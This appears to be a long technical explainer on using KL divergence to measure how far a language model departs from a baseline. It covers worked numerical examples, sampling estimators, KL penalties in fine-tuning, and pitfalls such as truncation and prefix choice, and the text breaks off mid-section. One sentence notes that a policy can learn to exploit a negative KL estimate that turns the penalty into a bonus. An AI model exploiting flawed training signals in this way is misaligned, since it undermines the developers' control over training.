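# KL divergence as a measure of how far a language model departs from its baseline

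## What is compared, and what does KL divergence measure?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It applies directly to language models because they assign probabilities to texts. Researchers use it to measure how far a prompt shifts a model from its default behavior, or how much a round of training changes it from the previous version. Developers also add it to training as a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one.

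People may infer from a small KL divergence, for example, that a model is still safe, has forgotten little, or is practically the same model. To judge those inferences, we need to know exactly which two distributions KL divergence compares, and in which direction.

### Probabilities of tokens and of whole responses

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained further in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

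The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after everything that precedes it. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a response has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, its probability is their product, 0.216. Longer responses have tiny probabilities, even when they are predictable. For example, 200 tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ is about −44.6.

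A language model defines a distribution over the next token and a distribution over all the responses it could write to a prompt. KL divergence can be computed for either. The token-level divergence compares two next-token distributions after the same preceding text, and the sequence-level divergence compares two distributions over whole responses. A chain rule connects them. Each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so a single figure for a model is normally an average over a collection of prompts, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out.

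### Two kinds of departure

A model's probabilities can change while its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. For example, a prompt telling the model to answer in French makes French tokens likely and English ones unlikely. Experimenters can also change the probabilities with a steering vector, a list of numbers they add to the model's internal activations as it runs to push its output in some direction, such as towards politeness.

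*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) gives a simple example. The method takes the model's next-token prediction with the longest available context as the reference, shortens the context, and computes the KL divergence between the two predictions. The divergence takes in the whole distribution, whereas the probability of the actual next token covers only one entry in the vocabulary. KL divergence measures how much the prediction changed, but not whether it was any good.

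The other kind of departure comes from changing the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people supply prompts with the answers they want, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those answers. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains that the usual training loss equals KL(data ‖ model) plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model closer to the supplied answers, but plain SFT has no term for how far the model moves from its starting point.

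In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Practitioners call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token. One common method compares several responses to the same question and gives each a weight. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four responses that score 1, 0, 1 and 0 get the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. Many developers subtract from the score a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model at the start of training.

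The same two terms cover both kinds of change. The baseline distribution, or global distribution, contains the probabilities that a model assigns by default or assigned before the change. The local distribution contains the probabilities that it assigns in a particular context or after a particular round of training.

The names "local" and "global" are not standard, and other papers use them differently. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) uses them for two ways of rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one after unlikely tokens are deleted. Local decoding rescales at every token, while global decoding rescales once over whole texts. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) uses "global" for sequence-level divergence, measured over whole strings, and "local" for token-level divergence, measured over the next symbol.

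Researchers also choose the baseline. For their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books, then sharpened its probabilities so that likely tokens became likelier. They used this adjusted model as the baseline. The same policy would have a different KL divergence from GPT-2 as released, so a KL value is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

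### The definition, with three tokens

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over every outcome x. In words: draw samples from P, take log P minus log Q for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and is completing an order in a café. By default, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "tea", 0.3 to "coffee" and 0.2 to "water". We then tell the model in a prompt that the customer likes tea, and the probabilities become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

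| Token | Local | Baseline | log(local / baseline) | Share of KL(local ‖ baseline) | Share of KL(baseline ‖ local) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| coffee | 0.01 | 0.3 | −3.40 | −0.03 | 1.02 |
| water | 0.01 | 0.2 | −3.00 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | **0.60 nats** | **1.28 nats** |

Single terms can be negative, as the table shows. The sum never is, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical.

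The two orders give 0.60 and 1.28 because each takes its average over a different distribution. The largest relative change in the table is for "coffee", which is thirty times less likely under the local distribution than under the baseline. This change has little effect on KL(local ‖ baseline), where its weight is 0.01, but it supplies most of the total in KL(baseline ‖ local), where its weight is 0.3. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also fails the triangle inequality, so the divergence from one distribution to another can exceed the sum of the divergences through an intermediate distribution.

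The two directions differ more under a more extreme prompt. If "tea" rises to exactly 1 and the other two tokens drop to 0, KL(local ‖ baseline) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(baseline ‖ local) is infinite. The baseline gives "coffee" a probability of 0.3 and the local distribution gives it 0, so the "coffee" term contains the logarithm of 0.3 divided by zero, which is not finite. The 2014 article *relative entropy* defines a term as infinite where the second distribution gives zero probability and the first does not, and as zero where both give zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that, in fine-tuning, KL(policy ‖ reference) is finite only if the policy gives zero probability wherever the reference does.

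KL divergence is seldom infinite between two ordinary language models, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. It can be infinite when software removes unlikely tokens from one of the distributions. Even when finite, the divergence is asymmetric. KL(policy ‖ reference) increases a lot when the policy produces text the reference model almost never produces, but only a little when the policy stops producing text it used to produce.

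### Evidence about the source of a sample

KL divergence measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, to an observer trying to tell two distributions apart. In the café example, the observer knows both distributions, sees tokens drawn independently from one of them, and starts with even odds on which it is. Each "tea" multiplies the odds in favour of the local distribution by 1.96, each "coffee" divides them by 30, and each "water" divides them by 20. The natural logarithms of these factors are the entries in the fourth column of the table. KL(local ‖ baseline) is the average of these logarithms when the tokens come from the local distribution, which is 0.60 nats of evidence per token.

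Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so the observer needs about eight tokens on average to reach them. If the tokens come from the baseline, the evidence builds up at 1.28 nats per token and about four are enough. The same asymmetry appears here because the baseline produces "coffee" or "water" half the time, and either one is almost enough to identify it, whereas a run of "tea" builds up evidence against the baseline only gradually.

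In one set of runs, Ziegler and colleagues held a policy at a divergence of 8 nats from its reference over 24-token continuations. By the same reading, 8 nats are odds of roughly 3,000 to 1. An observer with access to both models could usually tell from a single continuation which of them wrote it, even though the divergence averages only a third of a nat per token.

Grouping outcomes can reduce the KL divergence but never increase it, because an observer who sees less detail has less evidence. If somebody records only whether the customer had tea or something else, the 0.60 nats shrink slightly. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses this property to bound the divergence between the frequencies of response classes, which is at most the divergence between the whole responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly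 splits the opposite order, KL(reference ‖ policy), into a part for how often the answers are correct and further parts for how the two distributions differ within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. The sequence-level divergence can therefore be large even if the rate of correct answers is unchanged and only the wording differs.

KL divergence is also an average, so two quite different changes can have the same value. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, shows that everything relevant to distinguishing two distributions lies in the full distribution of the log ratio under each of them. KL divergence is only the mean of the log ratio under one of them. For example, a second prompt might leave the model's outputs in their baseline proportions 95% of the time and, the other 5% of the time, produce a text that has a one in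 eight million chance under the baseline. Its KL(local ‖ baseline) is 0.60 nats, the same as for the customer fond of tea. The tea example is a mild preference visible in nearly every sample, while the second prompt's effect is almost invisible until the rare text appears.

### Names for the two orders, and two symmetric measures

Many authors call the two orders "forward" and "reverse" KL, but they disagree on which is which. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) study the penalty KL(policy ‖ reference) over whole responses and call it reverse. Mao and colleagues write the same order for next-token distributions and call it forward. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses "forward" for KL(reference ‖ policy), which agrees with Shah and colleagues but not with Mao and colleagues.

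In much of machine learning, "forward" KL means averaging over the target, the distribution that a model is supposed to imitate. In fine-tuning with a KL penalty, it is less clear that the reference model is the target, since the training is meant to move the policy away from it. Writing out the order, as KL(policy ‖ reference) or KL(reference ‖ policy), removes the ambiguity because the samples always come from the first distribution.

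People often choose the order of the two distributions for convenience. SFT starts from existing answers, so it is natural to average over the data. Reinforcement learning generates new samples from the policy at every step, and these can be used to estimate KL(policy ‖ reference).

Two other measures give the same value whichever distribution comes first. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1, and in the café example it is 0.48, the amount by which the probability of "tea" rose.

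Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M), where M is an equal mixture of P and Q. It is also symmetric, and it never exceeds 0.69 nats, because M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it. In the café example, it is 0.18 nats.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats, so a divergence of 0.60 nats means a distance of at most 0.55. The converse is false, because moving a millionth of the probability onto a text that has zero probability under the baseline produces a total variation distance of only about a millionth but makes KL(local ‖ baseline) infinite.

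*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) tests how much the choice of measure matters in one training setup. The experiment trains a student model's weights to match the output distribution of a teacher, which is the same model with a memory of earlier attempts in its context. Training on KL(student ‖ teacher) gave overall accuracies of 64.92% and 62.71% on the two models tested. KL(teacher ‖ student) gave 63.80% and 60.93%, and Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 59.69% and 62.04%.

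The proposed explanation is that averaging over the student's outputs concentrates the student on the teacher's most likely answers, which works well when the teacher's context has already led it to a correct answer. The two orders differ by less than two points, which is weak support for preferring either one in general. The gaps were wider on a single mathematics benchmark, where Jensen–Shannon divergence lost 13.1 points on one model and KL(teacher ‖ student) lost 6.6 points on the other.

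### From statistics to fine-tuning

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, introduced KL divergence, also commonly called "relative entropy", as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information. Shannon had worked on compressing and transmitting data. Verdú recounts that Kullback and Leibler saw a use for the quantity in statistical inference, especially in the theory of sufficient statistics, which concerns summaries of data that lose nothing relevant. *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the original purpose as discriminating between statistical populations, and lists "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence" among the measure's names. Interpreting KL divergence in terms of evidence is therefore close to its original purpose.

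The practice of using KL divergence to keep a trained system close to its baseline came through KL control, a family of problems in control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to models that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent neural network on melodies, kept a frozen copy of it as the prior policy, and then used reinforcement learning to reward a second copy for following rules of music theory. The objective was the expected reward, divided by a constant, minus KL(second copy ‖ frozen copy).

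Earlier work had used training on data only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then overwrote what the model had learned. With the penalty, Jaques and colleagues produced melodies that listeners rated as more pleasing than the original network's. They also applied the method to strings that encode drug-like molecules, and a larger share of the output was chemically valid.

Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to large text models and to rewards learned from people. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations or summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to score well on

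r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here r is the learned reward, π the policy, ρ the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty. The second term, averaged over responses from the policy, is β times KL(π ‖ ρ). The penalty kept the outputs varied and kept the policy to the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the definition of success, because the labellers judged only the style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on closeness to the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

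## How is the divergence computed for a language model?

The café example needed a sum of only three terms, but a real language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step and can write responses of almost any length, so nobody can list everything it might write. Researchers compute the divergence exactly for single tokens where they can and estimate the rest from sampled text.

### From single tokens to whole responses

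Let P be the local distribution, Q the baseline, and hₜ the prefix at position t, meaning the prompt plus the tokens already written. The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

log( P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ) = Σₜ log( P(yₜ | hₜ) / Q(yₜ | hₜ) )

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of this sum over responses from P. Take one position t and sort the responses by their prefix. Among responses with the same prefix, the next token is a sample from P(· | hₜ), so the log ratio at that position averages out to the token-level divergence after that prefix. Averaging over the prefixes and adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

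KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | hₜ) ‖ Q(· | hₜ) ) ], where the prefixes hₜ come from P

The sequence-level divergence is therefore the expected sum of the token-level divergences along a response sampled from the first distribution. The end-of-response marker counts as a token.

Suppose the café model writes a second token after the drink, "hot" or "iced". The prompt about tea leaves this choice unchanged after "tea" and "water", but after "coffee" it produces a divergence of 2 nats. The local distribution produces "coffee" once in a hundred orders, so the second token adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats to the first token's 0.60, and the sequence-level divergence is 0.62 nats.

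Computing the divergence in the opposite order, KL(baseline ‖ local), requires prefixes from the baseline. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) derives that version for fine-tuning. It computes the divergence at the first position exactly, then takes the later prefixes from responses that the reference model wrote.

### What can be computed exactly

The sequence-level divergence is a sum with one term for each continuation the model can write. GPT-2 can write about 7 × 10¹¹² 24-token continuations, and with no limit on length, the sum has infinitely many terms. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note that efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, which choose each symbol based on their current state, one of a fixed number.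 The researchers expect no such algorithm for neural networks.

The token-level divergence after one prefix takes little computation by comparison. It has one term for each token in the vocabulary, and both models compute the necessary probabilities anyway. But the calculation needs the full list of probabilities from both models, so anyone who sees only a model's text, or only the probabilities of its few most likely tokens, cannot do it.

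The standard method for whole responses is sampling. The code in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* generates responses with the model being trained, computes the log probability of each response under both that model and the baseline, and averages the differences.

### Three estimates from sampled tokens

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three formulas for the number to compute from each sample. They now appear throughout the software for fine-tuning language models. All three use the ratio r, the baseline probability of the sampled token divided by its local probability, and all three assume that the sample comes from the local distribution:

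k1 = −log r
k2 = ½ (log r)²
k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, is the log ratio from the definition, so its expected value is exactly KL(local ‖ baseline). Its average over a few samples can be negative, however.

Squaring the logarithm makes k2 non-negative, at the price of some bias. The average of r over local samples is 1, because multiplying each local probability by r gives the baseline probability, and those sum to 1. Since r equals e raised to the power log r, a series expansion gives

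1 = E[r] ≈ 1 + E[log r] + ½ E[(log r)²]

and so −E[log r] ≈ ½ E[(log r)²]. The left side is the average of k1 and the right side is the average of k2. They agree as long as log r stays small, which means that no token has changed much in relative terms.

Schulman designed k3 to be non-negative and unbiased. It adds r − 1 to k1, which doesn't change the average because r − 1 averages zero. Since r − 1 tends to be high when k1 is low, their variations partly cancel. No single value of k3 is below zero because log r never exceeds r − 1.

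The table applies the three formulas to the prompt that says the customer likes tea.

| Token | Local probability | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| coffee | 0.01 | 30 | −3.40 | 5.78 | 25.60 |
| water | 0.01 | 20 | −3.00 | 4.49 | 16.00 |
| Average | | 1 | **0.60** | **0.32** | **0.60** |
| Variance | | 12.3 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 8.8 |

Both k1 and k3 average 0.60, the true value, while k2 averages little more than half of that. But the variance of k3 is thirty times that of k1, so k3 needs thirty times as many samples for the same precision. Nearly all of k3's variance comes from "coffee" and "water", which the local distribution rarely produces but the baseline produces half the time. About two thirds of 20-sample batches contain neither word. In those batches, k3 averages 0.18, less than a third of the true value, and k1 averages 0.67.

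With a milder prompt, the ranking reverses. If the probabilities move only from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, the divergence is about 0.0008 nats. The standard deviation of a single sample is fifty times the divergence for k1 but about a third of it for k3, so k1 would need more than 20,000 times as many samples to be equally precise.

Schulman's tests were of this easier kind. He drew ten million samples from a normal distribution and estimated its divergence from a second one with the same width but a shifted centre. With a small shift, where the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. With a larger shift, where the true divergence was 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2's estimates averaged 25% too high. He concluded that k3 appeared strictly better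 than k2.

Schulman's second test had almost the same divergence as the café example, 0.5 nats against 0.60, but k3 still did slightly better than k1 in his test. The size of the divergence alone therefore does not determine which estimator is better. k3 does worse when the baseline often produces tokens that the local distribution makes very unlikely. The variance of r reflects this, at 1.7 in his test and 12.3 in the café example. When the two distributions are close for every token, r stays near 1 and k3 is the better choice. Fine-tuning a model to stop doing something can easily break that condition.

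Amini and colleagues encountered the problem with real models. Their reference model was a GPT-2 already adapted to film reviews, and they fine-tuned a copy of it to write positive ones. They took 512 prompts, each the first two to eight tokens of a review, and sampled 4,000 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned copy. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attributed the gap between the averages to numerical instability in computing r, which can be enormous for a whole response. The problem was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that the reference model was much more likely to write.

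Giving the correction a smaller weight can reduce k3's variance. In the café example, adding 0.15 × (r − 1) to k1 instead of r − 1 lowers the variance to 0.007. However, the best weight depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose 1. Amini and colleagues estimated the best weight from 1,000 samples. This removed the instability, but the standard deviation was 0.16, no better than with k1 alone.

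These results concern the value of the divergence. Shah and colleagues show that k3, which estimates that value correctly on average, can still push training in the wrong direction.

### Using the whole vocabulary at each step

The plain estimate uses probabilities for only the sampled token, even though the software has usually just computed them for all the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) object to the estimate for this reason in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, calling it "very rough and ill-behaved".

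Amini and colleagues propose sampling responses as before but replacing the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact token-level divergence at that position. They call this the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, after the Rao-Blackwell theorem. By that theorem, replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known (here, the prefix) leaves the overall average unchanged and cannot raise the variance. Every term is a true KL divergence, so the estimate is never negative.

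For the first token in the café example, this estimator always gives 0.60 nats. With the second token included, it gives 0.60 when the first token is "tea" or "water" and 2.60 when it is "coffee", which averages to the 0.62 nats found above. The estimate now varies only with which prefixes are sampled.

On the film reviews, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1. This is roughly half the variance, so the estimator needs about half as many responses for the same precision. The variance doesn't fall further because much of the variation between responses comes from their prefixes, and the exact sums don't reduce that variation.

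Papers disagree about how demanding the exact sum is, but their claims can all be right because some concern computing time and one concerns memory. Amini and colleagues show that adding up the terms takes less work than computing the probabilities. Samuel and colleagues used the estimator to train an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model and found the overhead negligible, since the estimator needs no extra pass through the policy. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, describe the memory needed for the exact sum during training as prohibitive. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the exact sum for a 1,000-token response involves 50 million probabilities per model, whereas k1 needs 1,000.

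Wang and colleagues therefore add up only the terms for the k most likely tokens, which hold most of the probability, and report that the result stays close to the Rao-Blackwellised estimate. Leaving out the other tokens can still cause large errors. In the café example, "tea" holds 98% of the local probability, but its term alone gives 0.66 nats for KL(local ‖ baseline), about 10% too high, because the missing terms are negative. For KL(baseline ‖ local), the "tea" term alone is −0.34, but the true value is 1.28.

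*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids this bias by adding one sampled token to stand for all the tokens outside the top k. The resulting estimate has the same average as one from a single sampled token, and its variance is no higher, provided that both methods sample from the same distribution. The more probability the top k tokens hold, the closer the estimate comes to the exact sum.

### Half the variance of the log ratio

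The expansion that explains k2 also yields a way to estimate the divergence without sampling from either model. When the log ratio is small for every outcome, its average is much smaller still, so its mean square is almost the same as its variance. Hence

KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ ½ Var[ log( P(y) / Q(y) ) ]

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that the same expression also approximates KL(Q ‖ P), so the order of the distributions stops mattering for very small changes. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use a token-level version. They add steering vectors just before the layer that scores the vocabulary, and for a small vector the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in those scores. The variance is zero when every score rises by the same amount, which leaves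 the probabilities unchanged.

For the mild prompt in the café, half the variance is within 0.2% of the true divergence. For the strong prompt it is far off. Samples from the local distribution give 0.15 nats, when the true divergence of the local distribution from the baseline is 0.60. Samples from the baseline give 1.92 nats, when the true divergence in the reverse order is 1.28.

The formula is useful for comparing many models at once, because every model can score the same fixed collection of texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each model by its list of log probabilities for these texts and estimates the divergence between any two models from the variance of the difference between their lists. The models can have different vocabularies, because the calculation uses only the probability of each whole text. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response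 Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to responses given a prompt.

Both derivations assume that the two models are close to each other and to the source of the texts. The 2026 work also raises the lowest 2% of log probabilities to a common threshold, to limit the influence of extreme values. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also weakens the clearest sign that two models differ, which is a text to which one of them assigns almost no probability. Such maps are better at showing which models are close together than at measuring, in nats, how far apart distant models are.

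### Whose text supplies the prefixes

Many experiments compare two models token by token along existing text and average the token-level divergences. The chain rule gives the sequence-level divergence only if that text was sampled from the first distribution in the formula. In the two-token café example, prefixes sampled from the baseline contain "coffee" 30% of the time. The second token then appears to add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 nats instead of 0.02, which makes the total 1.20 instead of 0.62.

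That 1.20 measures how differently the local model would continue texts that the baseline tends to write, which is neither KL(local ‖ baseline) nor KL(baseline ‖ local). This can be useful to measure, for example when a model has to continue documents written by people, but it needs its own label. It can also understate the divergence. If training has taught a model to open its answers in a new way and then continue in an unusual style, prefixes from the baseline will seldom contain the new opening, and the measurement will miss most of the change.

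The two sources of prefixes give similar results when the change is small. Entesari and colleagues take prefixes from the unsteered model so they can compute their penalty once and reuse it. They prove that the resulting error at each position is at most a multiple of the total steering at earlier positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using responses the trained version wrote. These are the right prefixes for KL(policy ‖ reference), but the paper reports Jensen–Shannon divergence.

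The sampling formulas give wrong results on text that the language model did not generate. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a function that computes k3, warns that the result on such text estimates neither KL divergence. In the café example, applying k3 to tokens from the baseline gives an average of 10.97, far above both divergences, 0.60 and 1.28. The error is easy to miss because the result is still positive. The same mistake with k1 gives −1.28, which is easier to recognize as an error because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

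### Which prompts, and how the average is taken

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of estimator. Suppose fine-tuning doesn't change a model's distribution over answers for 99 prompts, but produces a divergence of 20 nats on the hundredth. The average over all hundred is 0.2 nats. The average would be zero on a test set without the hundredth prompt and 20 nats on a test set made up of prompts like it. Sampling more responses to the same prompts makes the average for those prompts more precise, but doesn't measure the divergence on other prompts.

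The total divergence also depends on response length. A token-level divergence of 0.01 nats at every position adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. If training makes a model wordier, the total rises even when the model departs no further from its baseline at any single token. Cutting responses off at a maximum length lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, because the divergence at each missing position would have been positive or zero.

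Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, its library for training language models, recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10. Its sample settings limit responses to 32 tokens, and 10 nats spread over 32 tokens is about 0.3 nats per token. The same range cannot be applied to a model that writes 1,000-token solutions to mathematics problems, because 10 nats would then allow only 0.01 per token.

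There are two ways to average the divergence per token across responses. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total divergence of 2 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 10 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 12 nats over 1,010 tokens, or about 0.012 nats per token. Dividing each response's total by its own length gives 0.2 and 0.01, which average to 0.105, nearly nine times as much. The second result is higher because it gives the short response as much weight as the long one.

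Yu and colleagues monitor the variance of log ratios after dividing each ratio by the length of its response. Dividing a quantity by 100 divides its variance by 10,000, so for responses of 100 tokens, a variance of 0.0004 in these per-token ratios corresponds to a variance of 4 in the whole-response ratios. This gives a divergence of about 2 nats per response, if the approximation holds at all.

### Temperature and truncated vocabularies

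Software that generates text often adjusts the model's probabilities before drawing a token, most commonly by applying a temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. In the café example, applying a temperature of 0.5 to both distributions lowers KL(local ‖ baseline) from 0.60 to 0.42 nats but raises KL(baseline ‖ local) from 1.28 to 2.28 nats. A temperature of 2 lowers KL(local ‖ baseline) to 0.37 nats. There is no simple way to convert a divergence measured at one temperature into the divergence at another.

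Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.75, the café's local distribution keeps only "tea" and the baseline keeps "tea" and "coffee". After rescaling, KL(local ‖ baseline) is 0.47 nats and KL(baseline ‖ local) is infinite. The Qwen Pilot Team chose Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite, partly because they wanted to compare the truncated distributions that the models actually sample from.

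Truncation also biases k3, because r no longer averages 1 when the local distribution drops tokens that the baseline keeps. If the local distribution contains only "tea" and the baseline is not truncated, k3 is 0.19 for every sample, while the true divergence is 0.69. Because every sample gives the same value, the spread of the samples does not reveal the error.

Another mistake is to sample from a truncated distribution and then score the tokens with the full one. Suppose the policy gives the three drinks probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reference model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the software keeps only the policy's most likely token. Every sample is then "tea", with a log ratio of −0.67, although KL(policy ‖ reference) is 1.28. Hugging Face describes this problem and a similar one that occurs when the software forbids the end marker until a response reaches a minimum length.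 In training, a negative estimate turns the penalty into a bonus, which the policy can learn to exploit. Hugging Face advises turning off both kinds of truncation and the minimum length, and sampling from the plain distribution.

### What makes two figures comparable

A bare statement such as "the KL divergence was 4" leaves nearly all of these choices open. A usable one would look like this invented example:

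KL(policy ‖ reference) was 4.1 nats per response, with a standard error of 0.2. The reference was the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The policy generated eight responses to each of 500 held-out mathematics questions, sampling from the full vocabulary at temperature 1. The responses averaged 310 tokens, and none were cut off. The divergence for each response is the sum of the exact KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions at each position.

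Readers can divide the total of 4.1 nats by 310 tokens to get a pooled figure of 0.013 nats per token, or multiply the total by 1.44 to get 5.9 bits. They can also see that the figure covers only mathematics questions. If the example had given only 0.013 nats per token, they would need to know the length of the responses to recover the total. If it had left out the order of the distributions or the source of the prefixes, someone would have to run the models again to compare the figure with another.

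## How far does a prompt or a steering vector move a model whose weights stay the same?

The obvious baseline for a fine-tuned model is the model before training, but for a prompt the researcher has to choose one. The output under a persona prompt could be compared with the output under an empty prompt, the output under the developer's standing instructions, or the average output over many prompts. The choice affects both the KL divergence and what it measures.

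### Measuring from the average over contexts

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question under one of two equally common personas, an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says "yes" with probability 0.9 and the pessimist with probability 0.1, so the average probability of "yes" is 0.5. Without a persona, the model says "yes" with probability 0.8.

| Persona | Probability of "yes" | KL(persona ‖ average) | KL(persona ‖ default) |
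|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.37 nats | 0.04 nats |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.37 nats | 1.15 nats |
| Mean | | **0.37 nats** | **0.59 nats** |

The two personas are equally far from their average, but the pessimist is about thirty times as far from the default as the optimist.

The mean of 0.37 nats is also the mutual information between persona and answer, or how much seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about the persona. Before seeing the answer, an observer has log 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty. A "yes" makes the optimist 90% likely and a "no" makes the pessimist 90% likely, so either answer leaves 0.325 nats, a reduction of 0.368.

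This holds for any set of contexts. Let P_c be the distribution over responses in context c, P̄ the average of these distributions, and Q any baseline. The log ratio splits into two parts:

log( P_c(y) / Q(y) ) = log( P_c(y) / P̄(y) ) + log( P̄(y) / Q(y) )

Now average over contexts and over the responses in each. The first part becomes the mutual information. The second part depends only on the response, and responses pooled over all contexts follow P̄, so it becomes KL(P̄ ‖ Q). Hence

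mean of KL(P_c ‖ Q) = I(context; response) + KL(P̄ ‖ Q)

In the example, KL(P̄ ‖ Q) is 0.22 nats, and 0.37 + 0.22 = 0.59. The 0.22 doesn't come from differences between the personas. If both said "yes" half the time, the mutual information would be zero, but the mean divergence from the default would still be 0.22. A mean divergence from the empty prompt therefore can't show whether different prompts have different effects or all have the same one.

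Using the average distribution over contexts, P̄, as the baseline gives the lowest mean divergence, because any other baseline Q adds KL(P̄ ‖ Q), which is never negative. With N equally common contexts, the mean divergence from P̄ cannot exceed log N, which is 0.69 nats for two contexts and 4.6 for a hundred. The mean divergence from any other baseline has no such limit.

The drawback of this baseline is that it depends on the mix of contexts. If 90% of users choose the optimist, the average probability of "yes" rises to 0.82, and the pessimist's divergence from the average rises from 0.37 to 1.24 nats, although its prompt and answers have not changed.

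### Informative words and persuasive contexts

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, used the average over contexts as the baseline for single words. In a corpus of 17 million words, they counted how often other words occur near each word and computed the KL divergence of this neighbour distribution from the overall word frequencies. The overall frequencies are the average of the neighbour distributions, weighted by how common each word is, so the mean divergence is again a mutual information.

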